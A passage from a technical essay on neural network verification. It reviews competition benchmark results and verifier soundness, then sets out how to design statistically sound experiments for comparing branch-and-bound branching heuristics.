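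ACT's result on the vision-transformer benchmark is hard to judge. The benchmark's proposers removed most attackable images from it and warn that it may not reveal soundness problems. ACT certified all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT's method may be much better for these networks, but on CIFAR-100 it certified only 35 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN certified 127. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN's score on the vision-transformer benchmark would rise from 61.5 to 100 and Vibecheck's from 55.5 to 90.2.

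Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. One is SAT ReLU, for which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester converted 100 random logical formulas into networks. He knew in advance that exactly half of the instances had counterexamples. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one.

The other benchmark, SoundnessBench, builds on 2024 work by Zhou and colleagues. The α,β-CROWN team designed its artificial instances, some of which have hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. The 2026 version has 60 instances.

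| Verifier | Certified | Falsified | Wrong answers | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN answered 59 instances correctly, six more than Vibecheck, but its one wrong answer put it in second place on its own team's benchmark. Ladner and colleagues don't state whether that answer was a false certificate or an invalid counterexample.

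The results for PyRAT and CORA are also reassuring. At least 45 instances had counterexamples, and the two verifiers found few or none of them, but where they found none, they left the instance undecided instead of falsely certifying it. If these were a random sample of instances with counterexamples, the Wilson interval for the rate of false certificates would still reach about 8%. The networks are also small and use only common components, so the benchmark doesn't test how a verifier handles transformers.

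The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with every certificate. A separate program could then check the proof, and readers would no longer have to trust the verifier that produced it. Proof checking would remove the gap between exact arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic of a deployed network only if the proofs also covered rounding.

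## Designing a test that can rank two branching heuristics

The competition compares whole verifiers, so ranking two branching heuristics requires a separate experiment. Researchers in integer programming and SAT solving have long studied how such experiments go wrong, because their solvers also have to choose what to split on.

### Races and controlled experiments

In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) complained that most tests of algorithms were races. Developers put every improvement they could think of into a new program, ran it against its rivals on standard problems, and published if it won. A race shows which program is faster but not why, because the programs differ in many ways. The standard problems are also biased. They usually enter the literature because a published algorithm solved them well, and later algorithms are more likely to get published if they do well on the same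 problems.

Hooker's example of a better experiment concerns branching in SAT solvers. One explanation of why some branching rules work well was that they choose splits likely to leave a solvable subproblem. Another was that they choose splits that simplify the subproblems as much as possible. Hooker and a colleague built mathematical models of both explanations and tested the predictions on plain solvers that differed only in the branching rule. The results contradicted the first explanation's predictions and agreed with the second's. Their solvers were slower than some published ones, but this didn't matter because they were trying to explain branching rather than build the fastest solver.

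Hooker also recommends factorial designs, in which researchers vary several factors and test every combination. For verifiers, they could test all eight combinations of two heuristics, two bounding methods and two ways of training the network. This would show whether a heuristic's lead depends on the bounding method, as FSB's lead over BaBSR on the Deep network probably did.

### Performance variability

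Even a carefully controlled experiment can mislead if the same program behaves differently from one run to the next. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) repeats an example that Emilie Danna presented in 2008. The same version of the commercial optimiser CPLEX solved a sports-scheduling problem without any branching on a Linux machine, but needed 1,426 branch-and-bound nodes on a machine with a different architecture and operating system.

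Programs like CPLEX score each candidate split and choose the one with the highest score. If two candidates tie, the choice may depend on their order in the file, and small rounding differences between machines can create or break ties. A single different choice can change the entire rest of the search.

Reordering the rows and columns of a problem can change the running time, although the problem stays the same. Lodi and Tramontani describe a test in which the solver SCIP ran on 100 orderings of each of 67 problems. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest on the most stable problem and 915 times as long on the least stable one.

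This variability makes it risky to select hard instances by one program's running time. Fischetti and Monaci chose 38 problems that CPLEX had found difficult and added a constraint that changed only the order of the variables. They tried nine random orders, and CPLEX was faster with eight of them, by up to 25%. Some of the problems had looked difficult only because the original order happened to slow CPLEX down, so almost any new order helped.

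Lodi and Tramontani show that this kind of selection can reverse a conclusion. They compared CPLEX with and without a useful feature on hard problems, using two definitions of "hard".

| Definition of a hard problem | Problems | Apparent effect of switching the feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Either version needed at least 1,000 seconds | 243 | 23% slower |
| The default version needed at least 1,000 seconds | 207 | 18% faster |

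The OVAL benchmark has a similar weakness, because Lu and Kumar used BaBSR's results to choose its perturbation radii.

In another test, Lodi and Tramontani changed only CPLEX's random seed. The average time over 3,121 problems stayed the same, but on the 236 hardest it rose by 8%. An 8% speedup on a few hundred hard problems could therefore come from the random seed alone.

### Repeated runs of SAT solvers

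Nikolić (2010), in *Statistical Methodology for Comparison of SAT Solvers*, measured how often this noise changes a ranking. He ran four solvers on 50 shuffled versions of each formula, with a limit of 1,200 seconds. Depending on the versions, the solver MiniSAT 09z solved between 111 and 161 of 292 industrial formulas. This range probably combines the luckiest and unluckiest version of every formula, and a random choice of versions would vary less. Even so, when he simulated 10,000 comparisons of each pair of solvers using randomly chosen versions, the usual loser won 6%, 8% and 26% of the time in the three closest pairs.

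Nikolić's remedy is to run both solvers on several shuffled versions of every formula and estimate

π = P(solver 1 is faster) + ½ P(tie),

where a tie means that both solvers time out. He averages the estimates over all formulas and tests whether the average differs from one half. The estimates settled down after about 10 to 15 versions per formula. On the industrial formulas, MiniSAT 09z had an average of about 0.555 against one rival. Nikolić found this difference highly significant statistically, but it falls below the size that he considers worth caring about.

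The problem also affects competitions. *Competitions in AI* (2023) calculates confidence intervals for scores in SAT, planning and computer vision contests. It finds that many solvers were statistically tied and that some ranks changed.

### What carries over to GPU verifiers

These effects can't be assumed to be the same size in a GPU verifier, which is a very different program from CPLEX, but their causes exist in verifiers too. BaBSR gives neurons a and b the same score in the small example network, so their order decides which one it splits. The choice is harmless there but might not be in a larger network. GPUs can add numbers in a different order from run to run, which can reverse the ranking of two neurons with almost equal scores. In the ReluSplitter experiments, α,β-CROWN timed out on some networks and quickly solved others that computed the same function.

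GPU verifiers may show less variability because they split many regions at once, which could make a single unlucky choice matter less. Researchers can measure the variability by reordering the neurons within each hidden layer, together with their weights, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Davis and colleagues report no repeated runs in their lookahead experiments, so the amount of noise in their times is unknown.

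### Fewer branches, less time, more certificates

One branching heuristic can be better than another by needing fewer branches, taking less time, or certifying more inputs within a time limit. A researcher should decide which of these to test, because a heuristic that is better by one measure may not be better by the others.

Hooker prefers counting nodes to measuring time when the aim is to understand branching, because the count doesn't depend on the machine or the programmer's skill. Time then follows from the number of nodes and the work per node. If a heuristic simulates splits, researchers should count those separately, because they also take time. Davis and colleagues describe an easy instance on which Marabou spent 2.17 of its 2.48 seconds on lookahead, and a hard one on which it spent 7 of 66 seconds.

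Branch counts are misleading when runs time out. A heuristic that chooses quickly gets through more branches before the time limit, so its average branch count is higher even if its choices are just as good. To avoid this, the test can limit the number of branches instead of the time and compare the share of instances that each heuristic settles within, say, 10,000 branches.

A claim about time has to include the time spent choosing which neuron to branch on, and a claim about certificates also depends on the time limit. Li, Song and Li found that their heuristic, DRG, was faster than BaBSR on most instances of the Wide network but certified no more of them. A researcher could report this as a success or a failure, depending on which claim they set out to test.

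### What to keep the same

Both heuristics should run in the same version of the code, on the same hardware, with the same bounding method, attack and batch size. Researchers should also alternate the runs so that any machine slowdown during the day affects both heuristics equally.

Some parts of a modern verifier interact with branching. The exact solver that α,β-CROWN can use on smaller networks does its own branching, so an instance it settles gives no evidence about the heuristic under test. α,β-CROWN also derives some of its cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search, so a heuristic could do well because its splits happen to produce useful cuts. The main experiment would be clearest with both features switched off. A second experiment with everything switched on would show whether any gain remains in the program people use.

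### Choosing the instances

The main analysis should cover only instances that need branching, because the heuristic has no influence on the others. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that on four image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN's attack solved all the falsifiable instances before branching began. A quick bound also proves many inputs robust at that stage.

In the lookahead experiment on the network CNN-A-Mix, FSB and lookahead each solved 83 instances, but only 32 of these needed branching. Lookahead saved an average of 1.55 seconds over all 83 instances and 4.02 seconds over the 32. Either average gives a total saving of about 129 seconds, so practically all of it came from the instances that needed branching.

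To find these instances without favouring either heuristic, a researcher can draw inputs at random, run the attack and the quick bound once, and keep every correctly classified input that remains undecided. Neither heuristic has run yet, so an unluckily slow run by one of them can't affect the selection. Any later division into easy and hard instances should use both heuristics' times, as in the first row of the CPLEX table.

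### Tuning both heuristics

Hooker thought tuning was one of the hardest parts of a fair comparison. Developers adjust a new program until it works well on the test problems, and it's unclear how much they should adjust the rival. Using default settings doesn't solve this, because the developers also choose the new program's defaults. An established program can also have an advantage, since people may have spent years improving it.

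Poor tuning can distort a comparison, as it has in certified training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos gave every training method the same number of trials in an automatic search for good settings. CROWN-IBP, one of the older methods, gained almost 6 percentage points of natural accuracy over the best published results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Part of the apparent progress since CROWN-IBP had come from comparing well-tuned new methods with badly tuned old ones.

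A researcher could tune each branching heuristic's settings, such as the length of FSB's shortlist or the number of lookahead levels, for the same amount of computing time. The tuning should use networks that don't appear in the final test. A heuristic with many settings needs a longer search than one with few, so equal computing time is not perfectly fair. Publishing the results before and after tuning lets readers see how much tuning changed them. Software can do the tuning, and Kaulen and Hoos published a paper in 2026 on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically.

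### Repeating runs or adding inputs

Nikolić suggests using fewer formulas if repeated runs would otherwise cost too much. For verifiers, I​t is usually better to do the opposite.

 Suppose a heuristic's lead varies between instances with variance B and between repeated runs of one instance with variance W. With n instances and r runs of each, the variance of the average lead is

(B + W/r)/n.

If the researcher has time for R runs, n = R/r and the variance becomes (rB + W)/R, which is smallest when r = 1. A new input therefore always adds more information than another run of an old one. Repeating every run makes sense when instances are scarce, as industrial SAT formulas often are, but image test sets contain thousands of inputs.

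A few repeats are still useful for measuring the noise. A researcher could run FSB twice on the same 200 instances with different random seeds. If three instances time out under only one of the seeds, a difference of three instances between FSB and a new heuristic is little evidence that either is better.

Researchers who repeat runs should report the average, not the best. Lodi and Tramontani cite a benchmark of 87 problems on which CPLEX's typical time was 50.6 seconds with its default seed. Taking the best of five other seeds for each problem reduced the typical time to 29.9 seconds, with no change to the program.

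The researcher should also choose the main measure, the time limit and the number of inputs before the final runs, and publish the result of every run. Otherwise, they can usually find a measure that favors the new heuristic by trying the number of branches, mean time, median time and number of solved instances.

### How many inputs a comparison of certificates needs

Only discordant instances count in McNemar's test, so the first step is to work out how many of those the experiment needs. Let q be the share of discordant instances that the better heuristic wins. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. For a power of 80% at the usual 0.05 threshold, the approximate number of discordant instances is

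d = [1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − ½)².

If the better heuristic wins 75% of them, d is about 29. The number of inputs then depends on how often the heuristics disagree.

| Share of discordant instances won | Discordant instances needed | Inputs if 2% are discordant | Inputs if 0.5% are discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 9,700 | 38,800 |
| 75% | 29 | 1,450 | 5,800 |
| 90% | 10 | 500 | 2,000 |

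The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers. With 29 discordant instances, the exact test requires 21 wins, and a heuristic that wins 75% of the time has only a 71% chance of getting them. With 30 instances, the test still requires 21 wins, and the chance rises to 80%.

In the second row, a discordance rate of 2% corresponds to a gain of one percentage point in certified accuracy, and a rate of 0.5% corresponds to a quarter of a point. Real heuristics can differ by even less. Lookahead solved two more instances than FSB out of 1,072. If those two were the only discordant instances, finding 29 discordant instances would take about 15,500 inputs.

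Since nobody knows the discordance rate in advance, a researcher can instead process inputs in random order until 30 are discordant. The test remains valid because the stopping rule depends only on the number of discordant inputs, not on which heuristic wins them.

### Why running time needs fewer inputs

If one heuristic solves an instance in 40 seconds and another takes 200, both score the same in a count of solved instances, but a comparison of times captures the difference. When an instance needs branching and at least one heuristic solves it, one is almost always faster than the other, so nearly all of these instances count in a sign test.

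In the lookahead experiment, FSB solved 411 instances that needed branching, or 38% of the inputs. If one heuristic is faster on 75% of such instances, 29 are again enough to rank the two, but here a random sample of only about 76 inputs would contain that many.

Estimating the size of the speedup takes more data. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time ratio, detecting an average ratio of ρ with 80% power takes about

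7.85 × s² / (ln ρ)²

instances. To detect a 16% reduction in time, which is typical of lookahead in α,β-CROWN, a researcher would need about 65 instances if s is 0.5 and about 260 if s is 1. A pilot run can provide an estimate of s.

These calculations are about the typical instance, not the total time. Comparing mean times in seconds can require far more inputs, because a few slow runs dominate the means.

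### Dividing the runs among networks

Testing more inputs doesn't make up for testing too few networks, because one heuristic's lead over the other may differ between networks. Suppose the logarithm of the time ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5 between inputs on the same network, and its average for each network has a standard deviation of 0.1 between networks. The average speedup then has these approximate margins of error.

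| Networks | Inputs per network | Total inputs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | ±13% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | ±9% |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±7% |

With 20 networks, 400 inputs give a more precise answer than 10,000 inputs on five. Extra networks cost something too, because someone has to train them and check that the verifier supports them. If adding a network costs as much as C inputs, the best number of inputs per network is

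√(C × variance between inputs / variance between networks).

With C = 40 and the standard deviations above, this comes to about 32.

### Cost and sampling by difficulty

Testing 5,800 inputs can take days even on one network. In Kaulen's runs on the standard CNN-7 at 2/255, 6.58% of inputs timed out at 1,000 seconds. At that rate, the timeouts alone would take about 106 hours per heuristic, or almost nine days for two heuristics on one GPU.

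A test takes less computing time if it concentrates on the instances where the heuristics are likely to differ. Kaulen, König and Hoos list several measures available before branching starts, including the first lower bound, the number of unstable neurons and the gap between the two highest class scores. A researcher can use these to sort the inputs into groups, sample some groups more heavily, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

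Suppose the attack and the quick bound settle 8,500 of 10,000 images. Of the rest, 1,000 have a bound just below zero and 500 have a much lower one. The researcher tests 200 of the first group and 250 of the second.

| Group | Images | Tested | Weight | A's lead in the sample | Estimated lead in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled without branching | 8,500 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Bound just below zero | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
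| Much lower bound | 500 | 250 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Heuristic A's estimated lead is 35 images, or 0.35 percentage points of certified accuracy. Without the weights, the lead would appear to be 13 images out of 450, or 2.9 points. The experiment requires 450 branch-and-bound runs per heuristic instead of 1,500. A confidence interval has to account for the weights, for example by resampling within each group.

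More aggressive methods choose each new instance based on earlier results. Anastacio, Matricon and Hoos, in *Instance Selection Methods in Automated Algorithm Configuration*, report that strategic selection made comparisons between configurations 5 to 3,000 times faster than random sampling. This could save much time during tuning, where the aim is to find the better setting quickly. For the final test, random sampling within groups is safer, because the researcher knows each instance's chance of selection and can estimate without bias how much better one heuristic is than the other.

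Stopping runs early when a model predicts they will fail also saves time, but it can bias the comparison. A model trained on FSB's runs may make wrong predictions for a new heuristic and stop some runs that were about to succeed.

### When a speedup is too large to need a test

Some researchers would object that all this is excessive for a large speedup that anyone can reproduce. If a new heuristic is ten times as fast on each of 20 randomly chosen instances that need branching, it is clearly faster on that network, and a sign test, with a p-value of about 0.000002, would only confirm that.

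A speedup is enough to rank two branching heuristics on a set of instances when it is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, it appears on nearly every instance, and neither heuristic was used to select the instances. To support a general claim, the speedup must also appear on several different kinds of network.

A large average speedup is not enough to rank one heuristic above another, because a single timeout can produce it. SCIP's times on one problem varied by a factor of 915 with no change to the algorithm. Repeating the experiment on the same instances doesn't remove selection bias, because any favourable instances are included every time. The speedups of 7.5% to 22% for lookahead in α,β-CROWN are modest, and close enough to the noise that Lodi and Tramontani measured on hard problems that repeated runs would be worth the computing time.
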